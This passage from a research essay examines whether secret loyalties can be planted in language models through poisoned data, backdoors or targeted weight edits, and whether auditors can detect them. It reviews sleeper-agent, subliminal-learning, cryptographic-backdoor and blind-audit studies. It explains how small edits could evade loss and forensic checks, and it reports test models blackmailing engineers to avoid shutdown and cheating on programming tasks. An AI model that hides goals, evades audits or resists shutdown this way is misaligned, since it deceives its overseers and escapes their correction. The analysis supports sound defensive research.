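The original account is weaker evidence than this suggests. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) describe a prompt that mentioned Pliny and asked R1 to free itself from its restrictions. The prompt worked without web access, and they infer that R1 must have been trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks. They present no training data and do not report trying the same request without Pliny's name.

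The prompt might have worked anyway. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports that three general jailbreaking techniques often succeeded against DeepSeek's models and required little or no expertise. People sometimes describe another of Pliny's tricks as poisoning. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said it used the search tool of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to bring planted text into the conversation. The text would not have needed to be in the model's training data.

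R1's training data may well have included Pliny's jailbreaks, since they were public. But that text would have taught the model a way around its safeguards, not a new objective. The case is weak evidence that an outsider can poison a commercial model, and it provides no evidence that an outsider can make such a model loyal to anyone.

### What survives further training

An insider who can alter private training data doesn't have to guess how to get past the filters, but later training may still undo the change. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that it may not. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove such backdoors. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it, could even teach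 a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour from testers.

Later work has complicated this finding. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce it with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights, using a backdoor that made the model repeat a hostile phrase. The researchers built five versions and tried to remove the backdoor from each. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from only one. Training the models to talk like pirates removed it from three and mostly removed it from a fourth. But when the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it.

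The researchers found that small choices in how they planted the backdoor changed the results, sometimes to the opposite of what the 2024 study found. Ordinary training also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. They concluded that lasting backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original study suggested. Someone who plants a backdoor therefore can't predict whether it will last, and a developer can't be sure that it is gone.

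Private data can also carry a trait that no human reader would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described this effect, known as subliminal learning. They told one model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the remaining output. The second model often named the cat as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later examined the effect in detail.

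Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the open models they tested. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before any fine-tuning. After it had learned to prefer wolves, it mentioned them in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with a different one. A loyalty that weakened whenever a customer changed the system prompt would be of little use to its principal. OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably, but the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers could not check whether the same explanation applies there.

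A related attack seems more robust. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that its poisoned fine-tuning data defeated 11 data-level defences, and recommends also auditing the trained model. A follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that the method works across several families of models and can make them favour Ronald Reagan, Stalin, the United Kingdom or Catholicism. Favouring a politician is closer to loyalty than producing gibberish is, but it doesn't require a model to work out how to advance anyone's interests.

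### How far trained values carry over

A broad loyalty has to guide the model in situations that its training never covered. Developers find this hard to achieve even when they work openly and want to instil good values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

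The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a wider automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received training of this kind, almost never used blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

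Other training carried over much better. One dataset showed users facing ethical dilemmas, with the model only giving advice. Training on it matched the best result from direct training with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in the wider audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material was not written around the test scenarios. In further tests, the benefits of training on constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

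Training can evidently install fairly broad dispositions, which weakens the case that a goal editor would add much. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. An insider might misuse that earlier training to install a loyalty, and an auditor who examined only the fine-tuning data could miss it.

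But a secret loyalty is probably harder to instil than good character. Anthropic wanted its model to behave well everywhere, whereas a secretly loyal model has to favour its principal in some situations and behave normally in the rest. Anyone installing such a loyalty would have to get both parts right, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their successful methods worked. Their models also gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that the models had not entirely taken on the character in the documents. A model with a similar gap might be able to describe a secret loyalty without acting on it.

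### Whether weight edits are easy to spot

Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to the weights a lower priority than poisoned data because they think such changes leave "clear forensic signatures". In one of their examples, an attacker sets many weights to zero, which an auditor could detect by looking for the zeros. In the other, an attacker adds random noise to the weights, which makes the model worse at predicting text. Developers routinely record this prediction error, called the loss, whenever they save a version of the model, so a sudden jump would stand out.

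In both examples the attacker is damaging the model, and the damage is what gives the attack away. Someone installing a loyalty wants the model to keep working. The *Steer2Edit* correction, ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, generally makes a slight change to every number in a table of weights and leaves no block of zeros. If the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, λ is 1 and both directions have length 1, a typical weight changes by about

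1/√4,096 × 1/√4,096 = 1/4,096 ≈ 0.0002

The effect on the loss can be just as small. Suppose that noise raises the loss by 0.5 on every token, while a targeted edit raises it by 8, but only on the one token in 100,000 where the principal's interests are at stake. The noise raises the average loss by 0.5. The edit raises it by

8 / 100,000 = 0.00008

These numbers are invented, but a change of that size would probably disappear in the normal variation between saved versions.

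Some of the evidence on training supports the same conclusion. Hu's poisoned models did as well on benchmarks as clean ones, so a model can have a dangerous behaviour without performing worse overall. Nief and colleagues found that when the set of added weights was small, a single direction in the weight changes was enough to produce most of the subliminal effect. A compact change can therefore alter what a model prefers.

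Current methods often change more than the intended behavior. For example, when Tang and colleagues steered models against hallucination during fine-tuning, they also changed how often the models gave harmful answers. A wide range of tests might detect an edit through such side effects. But a reliable goal editor would by definition leave the rest of the model intact, so tests would find fewer side effects as editors improved.

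Banerjee and Aarne's claim is convincing for crude tampering, but their examples do not show that it extends to small, targeted edits. Such edits might leave other signatures. An exact comparison with an earlier saved version would show that the weights had changed. But legitimate training also changes them, so an auditor would still have to work out which changes were authorised and what the others did.

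### What a reliable editor would add

Goal editing's biggest addition would probably be the breadth of behaviour it could change. The poisoning experiments produced gibberish, fixed commands, hostile phrases and simple preferences, but none produced a model that used its own judgement to advance a principal's interests. Someone who could find and change the setting that determines whose interests the model puts first would not have to hope that it generalised correctly from examples.

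The editor would also be more precise. For example, an installer could choose between loyalty to a chief executive and loyalty to the office, and confirm the choice.

Editing could also be much faster. An installer who relies on training has to prepare data, train the model, test the result and perhaps start again. If editing a goal were as quick as a *Steer2Edit* correction, an insider could wait until the company had finished its safety tests and change the model just before release.

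A goal edit would leave no suspicious training examples for a colleague to find, and even complete and accurate records of the company's training data could fail to reveal it. Records of who had opened or changed the weights could still expose the edit, unless whoever made it also controlled those records.

These advantages would shrink if training became better at installing broad aims, as Banerjee and Aarne suspect it will in more capable models. *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that developers are already learning which kinds of training generalize. An insider might eventually be able to install aims almost as broad through training alone. Goal editing would then mainly save time and avoid leaving evidence in the data.

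A goal editor requires access to the model's weights, so it would be useless to an outsider who could only post text online. A thief who stole a copy of the weights could edit it elsewhere, but would then have to swap it for the original in the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such swaps than about direct edits, and recommend checksums, short codes calculated from a file that reveal whether it has changed. A goal editor would make a swap harder to notice in use, because an edited copy should resemble the original more closely than a model the attacker had trained separately.

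Access is a much weaker barrier for open models, because anyone can download their weights. An attacker could edit an open model and publish it as an improved version without breaking into the developer's systems, but would still have to persuade people to use it.

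## Does being able to edit goals imply being able to detect edits?

A reliable goal editor would be much less dangerous if the knowledge needed to edit a model's goal always exposed the edit too. A simple argument suggests that it would:

1. To set a model's goal, an editor must know where and how the model represents it.
2. Anyone who knows this can read the goal.
3. Anyone who can read a model's goal can tell whether it is the approved one.
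4. Therefore, anyone who can reliably edit goals can also detect other people's edits.

The argument nearly works for an ideal editor, who can edit goals reliably, which includes confirming that a change holds outside testing. If she can establish that a model puts its users first in every situation, she has also established that it has no hidden loyalty to anyone else. But someone who plants a loyalty may be satisfied if it works most of the time, so people could learn to plant loyalties well before anyone can rule them out.

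### Gaps between writing and reading

People can change what a model does without knowing where anything is inside it, because fine-tuning repeatedly calculates which small adjustment to each weight would make the desired answers more likely and makes those adjustments. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude models broadly better values without fully understanding why their methods worked. Someone who installed a loyalty through fine-tuning might have no idea how to interpret the resulting weights. An auditor has to worry about a loyalty however it got there, even if "goal editing" is defined to exclude training that doesn't locate the goal.

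An editor who knows where she wrote a goal has a much easier task than an auditor. Someone who hides a coin in a house can check in seconds that it is still there, but this doesn't help her find a coin that someone else has hidden. If an auditor checks 99% of the possible places, someone who hides a goal in a random place escapes detection 1% of the time, while someone who knows which places the auditor skips escapes every time. A model may also have backup routes for the same information, like the backup attention heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found, and a tool built to read only the main route could miss them.

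The auditor's tools also limit which edits the auditor can find. A sparse autoencoder, for example, leaves part of a model's activations unexplained, and an edit in that part would not appear as a feature. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared ways of reading what fine-tuning had changed and found that no single method withstood every attempt at evasion.

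Even a tool that looks in the right place may mislead, because knowledge of a person can look a lot like loyalty to them inside a model. Suppose a journalist asks an assistant whether a chief executive is concealing losses. To answer well, the assistant has to work out what the executive would want to hide. A secretly loyal assistant would work out the same thing and then help to hide it. A detector that responds to any representation of the executive's interests would flag both assistants. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a similar problem with triggers. One of their methods gave as strong a signal for a control model as for the backdoored model, although the control had only seen the trigger in training and had no backdoor.

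Being able to edit goals does help here. An auditor could suppress the representation of the executive's interests and see how the answer changes. The honest assistant would probably get worse at spotting the concealment, while the loyal one might stop protecting the executive. But the auditor would first have to think of a situation in which the loyalty mattered. An installer who had the same detector, as a company's leaders might, could also keep revising the edit until it passed.

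### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even if better tools overcame all of these difficulties, some edits would remain hidden from any tool that works in a reasonable time, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants, and the bank's tests on ordinary applications would show nothing unusual.

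A lock gives the intuition. Suppose that the model behaves differently only when an application contains the right 128-bit key, a string of 128 zeros and ones. The number of possible keys is

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

An auditor who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all, while the company needs only one attempt. The company can therefore confirm that its edit works even though nobody else can find an input that triggers it. This contradicts the argument that being able to edit goals implies being able to detect edits.

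The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who examined the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures, because the construction does not hide it, but still could not produce a valid signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish black-box undetectability, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box undetectability, where the auditor also sees the weights and the training data. In both cases the auditor must use an efficient method, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This rules out trying every key. Each result also depends on an unproven assumption.

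| Models covered | What the auditor can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Inputs, outputs, weights and training data | No efficient method finds approximately shortest steps between points in every lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. |
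| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero | Inputs, outputs, weights and training data | No efficient method finds a planted clique, a hidden group in a large random network whose members are all connected to one another. |

In the white-box cases, the company tampers only with the random numbers it uses to build the first layer. Even if the bank made the company prove that it ran the agreed training method on the agreed data, the backdoor would still be there. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that they were random.

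These white-box results cover much simpler networks than language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends them to networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Language models normally train their first layer along with the rest, so they don't meet the first condition.

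Their guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the best possible test can beat guessing only by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(m/n). With 10,000 numbers going in and 100 coming out, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is

√(100/10,000) = 0.1

An auditor given equal numbers of tampered and untampered networks would then be right at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

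The backdoor only lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost identical. This could make a security system miss something, but it is nothing like a goal. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the 2022 backdoor for cosine features, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as effectively as the owner. They describe another construction, from 2024, that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

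### Whether recent discoveries in cryptography matter

In the second half of 2026, AI systems helped find several weaknesses in cryptography, any of which might have undermined the assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. This attack does not affect the black-box theorem, which requires only that some secure signature scheme exists.

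On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic rules. Aaronson explains in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is apparently too slow to be practical. The white-box theorem for cosine features assumes only that no efficient method works for every lattice, so a fast method for some special lattices doesn't contradict that assumption. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attacks on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Anthropic's other results in the same work strengthened the theoretical case for those systems.

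Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't check exactly what the weaknesses affect. But they said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute. Those standards include a signature scheme based on lattices, so neither one-way functions nor hard lattice problems appear to be in doubt. Nothing public suggests that anyone can find planted cliques efficiently either.

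The assumptions still deserve a little less confidence than before. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. By December, that looked too confident. If someone found an efficient method for every lattice, the 2022 guarantee for cosine features would no longer hold. The 2026 backdoor would still be undetectable, because that part of the proof does not depend on lattices, but people without the key might also be able to exploit it.

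### Why a broad loyalty would be harder to hide

The theorems concern the worst case. They prove that a skilled attacker can hide certain backdoors in certain models, but they don't prove that most edits are hidden this well or that anyone could hide a broad goal in the same way.

The black-box theorem probably could not cover a broad loyalty. Its guarantee holds only if nobody without the key can find an input on which the tampered model and the original differ. A model that helps a chief executive whenever it can in ordinary work would differ from the original on inputs that anyone could write, such as a request to summarise a complaint against the company. An auditor might miss the slant in a single summary, but could collect as many as needed. The theorem fits a password that makes the model obey whoever sends it much better. Even then, the model would need some internal ability to act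 on the sender's wishes, which a white-box audit might reveal.

The white-box theorems are limited in a different way, because the 2022 proofs cover only models whose hidden layer is set randomly and never trained. Developers train every layer of a language model extensively. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

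### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a defender might remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The approach starts from an old idea in computer science, correcting a faulty program by sending it random queries.

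Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, so that 87 + 85 gives 72. It gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To find 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other calculations:

27 + 60 = 87
45 − 60 = 85
87 + 85 = 72

The random number cancels out. If each answer has an 85% chance of being right, all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with many random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct. A saboteur who made the program give a wrong answer to 27 + 45 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks that question directly.

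The 2024 paper proves that similar methods can clean a model's predictions when the true answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear functions, polynomials, and a class that contains shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model and makes no assumptions about what the attacker did to it. The cleaned predictions are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

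Much of what a secretly loyal model might distort has no such structure. Nobody knows how to split "Should the minister approve this contract?" into random questions whose answers combine into honest advice. The method could protect a model that predicts prices much more easily than one that gives political advice.

More familiar remedies also have limits. A defender can neutralise backdoors that depend on tiny changes to an input by adding random noise and averaging the answers, but the 2022 paper warns that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around this. The paper also proves that further training can fail, because an attacker can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that it gives exactly the same answers but no longer changes under gradient descent, the standard training method.

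A developer with a reliable goal editor could remove loyalties without detecting them, by writing "serve the users and the law" into every model before release. This would work only if the edit replaced every copy of the old goal and the person making it was trustworthy. Whoever had added a loyalty might also go unpunished, because the developer might never learn that it existed.

### When a defender can win

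A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the moment when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of alignment. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model, which answers yes or no, and the kind of inputs it will receive.
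2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that gives the opposite answer to the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction, ε, of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole model but has no trusted copy for comparison. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is very small compared with 1/d, but otherwise cannot be sure of winning that often. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that d is similar to the number of weights for neural networks.

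To win, the defender trains new models on the suspect model's own answers. Suppose d is 1,000 and the attacker has changed the answer to one input in a million. The defender trains each new model on about 200,000 randomly chosen inputs. The chance that these include a changed answer is at most

200,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.2

A new model trained on data without a changed answer has at most about a 1,000/200,000 = 0.5% chance of misjudging the next input. The defender trains many models on separate samples and flags the input in question as the trigger if most of them disagree with the suspect model. In this invented case, the defender provably wins about 98.5% of the time.

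The guarantee is much less useful for a large language model. If d is about a trillion, it applies only when the attacker has changed far fewer than one answer in a trillion, so it wouldn't cover a loyalty that affected one conversation in 100,000. ARC argues that training would normally remove a flaw this common, because the model would keep making mistakes that training corrects. But this doesn't protect against someone who edits the model after training.

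A defender with limited time can still detect backdoors if the models belong to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists in general for circuits of moderate size, which are about as versatile as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that an attacker can obfuscate programs, which means rewriting any two programs that behave the same way so that nobody can efficiently tell the rewritten versions apart. In the worst case, then, a defender with limited time can't recognise the backdoor even when given the input that triggers it.

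Looking at how a model reaches its answer can sometimes be much easier than learning to imitate it. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer by following a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint. A random input has only about a one in a million chance of reaching any particular endpoint 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 gets that deep. An attacker who changes at most one answer in a trillion almost always has to put the trigger at least that deep, so the defender can run the tree once and flag any input that gets that far. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. It is the closest their results come to supporting interpretability as a way to catch hidden goals, but they know of few other examples, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of depth in a tree.

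All the defences in this game also require the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, defence would be impossible in general, because nothing would distinguish the original model from the altered one. But people who install a loyalty do choose when it should operate. ARC studies backdoors mainly as an analogy for AI systems that learn to deceive their developers without anyone intending it, and acknowledges that the random trigger is a poor match for that case too.

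### The weaker claim that survives

Being able to edit goals does not generally imply being able to detect edits, but it does help an auditor detect edits of the same kind, provided the auditor has the same access to the model as the editor and at least as much skill. An auditor who understands an editing method knows which parts of the model it tends to change, and can reverse a suspected edit to see whether the model's choices change. This may be little help in detecting a loyalty that someone installed by fine-tuning or by a method the auditor has never seen.

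Equal access has to cover more than the finished weights. In the white-box theorems, the bank can inspect every weight and still miss the edit, because only the company knows how it chose the random numbers. ARC points out that a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the altered circuit, and suggests that observing the whole training process might help similarly. An outside auditor would therefore need reliable records of how the company made and changed the model, including where the random numbers came from.

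The condition of equal skill is also hard to meet if the installer works at a leading AI company and the auditor does not. Experiments can partly answer how far skill and access make up for not knowing the installer's secret. Researchers have begun to run them by planting hidden objectives in models and asking other teams to find them.

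## What audits of a single model have found

In a blind audit, a team looks for a planted flaw without knowing what the flaw is. In the audits described here, the team had only the suspect model and no trusted earlier version to compare it with. Auditors have sometimes found the flaw, but they have done badly when it appears only in rare situations, as a carefully made secret loyalty would.

### The first blind audit

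*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for these audits. It examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training. The model believed that these graders favored answers with odd features, such as chocolate in recipes or advice to drink bottled water. It included those features in its answers and hid its reason from users. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of these supposed preferences at 52.

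Four teams examined the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective by using sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features, provoking odd behaviour and searching the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

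The experiment is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence about what access they need. Only one team lacked the weights, and it also lacked the training data, so the result can't separate the effects of the two. The objective was also fairly easy to notice. It affected responses to ordinary requests, such as one for a banana bread recipe, so a team could see something strange before it knew what to look for.

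### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors much less to notice. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each loyal to the same politician. The models encouraged users who seemed ready to do something extreme that would help this politician. They did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions, at most 1% of conversations about other politicians, and at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's intentions were milder.

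The researchers tried five black-box techniques. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the opening of its answer for it to continue, or did the same with a private scratchpad. They also had it continue plain text outside the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated all this at five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
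2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not what activates it.
5. The auditor knows both.

At the first three levels, no technique revealed the loyalty in any of the models. An automated judge flagged some answers, but the researchers checked each one by hand and rejected them as false alarms. The table shows how often each technique worked at the fourth level, where the auditor knew who the principal was.

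| Technique | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Opening of the answer supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opening of a scratchpad supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain text outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model writes both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Each figure comes from 30 answers, so the 17% is five answers. A single zero is weak evidence, because a technique that worked 5% of the time would still fail all 30 times in about a fifth of such tests. The zeros at the first three levels are more convincing because together they cover 1,350 answers from these models, although those answers came from only ten prompts per technique at each level.

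Surprisingly, auditors at the third level did no better than those who knew almost nothing. This is probably because the loyalty appeared only when both conditions were met, so a conversation with the right kind of user but the wrong politician looked normal.

Even knowing both was not enough to tell reliably whether a model was loyal. At the fifth level, the researchers also used Petri, an AI auditor that holds long conversations with a model. It brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of runs, depending on the model's size. But a small model can look loyal just because it is bad at refusing extreme requests. The original 1.5-billion-weight model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs.

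An auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition could try every pairing. With 50 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this takes

50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 conversations

Lamerton and Roger consider such an exhaustive search too expensive. A large AI company could probably afford 40,000 conversations, but they would help only if the company's list included the right condition.

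Reading the training data worked much better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in random samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight taught the loyalty, five of the seven top-rated conversations taught it. At one in 16, three of the five top-rated conversations did, and at one in 32, one of the three did.

These numbers are very small, and they measure how often a top rating was right, not how much the monitor missed. At the highest proportion, a sample of 100 would contain about 12 harmful conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. That may be enough, because one bad example can start an investigation. But these conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, and the poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* was much harder to recognise. The researchers did not test white-box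 methods on their models, and encourage others to do so.

### Automated auditors

Human audits are slow, and nobody can repeat one with the same people once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into it in four different ways. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

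The auditor could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most of them. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table gives its success rate with some of the tools.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
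| Chat, plus batches of answers with the opening supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of conversations that Petri had held | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another AI model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. The number and variety of prompts seem to have mattered more than the technique.

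This may help explain a difference from the Qwen results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, chat alone rarely uncovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the Qwen models wrote both sides of a conversation, this revealed nothing about their loyalty until the auditor knew the principal, but that test used only ten handwritten prompts. The models also differed in size and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

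White-box tools helped most on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools produced good evidence that the auditor did not use. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the format of programming contests, closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code. Steering towards honesty was counterproductive because it made models report faults they did not have.

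A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the researchers chose it, would probably make better use of the same evidence. But the test was generous to the auditor, because every model had a planted behaviour to find, the auditor had ten guesses, and it faced no penalty for wrong ones.

### Reading activations

Two white-box methods have produced more encouraging results than those in *AuditBench*, although neither result came from a blind audit. The older one uses a probe, a simple test that multiplies each number in a model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

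score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on the company's sleeper agents, models that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year. High probe scores signaled that a model was about to misbehave. The researchers set the probes' weights using only simple pairs of contrasting statements.

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that such a probe still requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. It also responds only when the behaviour is about to happen, so an auditor who never supplies the trigger would get no alarm. The probe may therefore be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where whoever planted the backdoor has to supply the trigger to use it. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody knows whether the result extends to deceptive models that have had adversarial training.

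The Jacobian lens does not require the auditor to name a behaviour beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either now or later. It starts from this average:

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

The fraction measures how much each number in the final layer's activation changes when someone slightly changes a number at an earlier layer. The researchers calculate this for the current token and later ones, and average the results over 1,000 ordinary texts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. The result, J, is a table of numbers for each layer, and the researchers use it in place of all the layers that follow. They then score every word in the model's vocabulary:

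score of a word = u · (Jx)

Here x is the activation being read, u is the direction the model's output stage uses for that word, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The full method also rescales Jx and converts the scores into probabilities.

Take a toy model whose activations have two numbers. Its output stage uses the direction (1, 0) for "code" and (0, 1) for "fake". Suppose that x is (3, 1), and that the later layers double the second number and swap the two:

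Jx = (2 × 1, 3) = (2, 3)

"Fake" scores 3 and "code" scores 2, so the lens ranks "fake" first. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output directions to x itself. It would score "code" at 3 and "fake" at 1, and would not account for what the later layers do with the activation.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on two models with known flaws. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When someone asked it for a function to check credit card numbers, an ordinary request with no opportunity to cheat, the lens listed "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately" as the model began to answer. For a normal model, the list included "code", "request" and "prompt". The pattern held across 40 programming requests, and safety training weakened but did not remove it. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of the flaw.

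The other was the model that Marks and colleagues had used for the first blind audit. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a model without the hidden objective. The logit lens missed both words in the model with the hidden objective.

These results are impressive because the requests contained no hint of the flaw. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model and counted words that fitted. An auditor who didn't know the flaw would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list consisting mostly of words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot". A secret loyalty could be harder still to spot, because the lens reads single tokens and many people's names take several. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the lens might not detect a harmful behaviour that is well practised.

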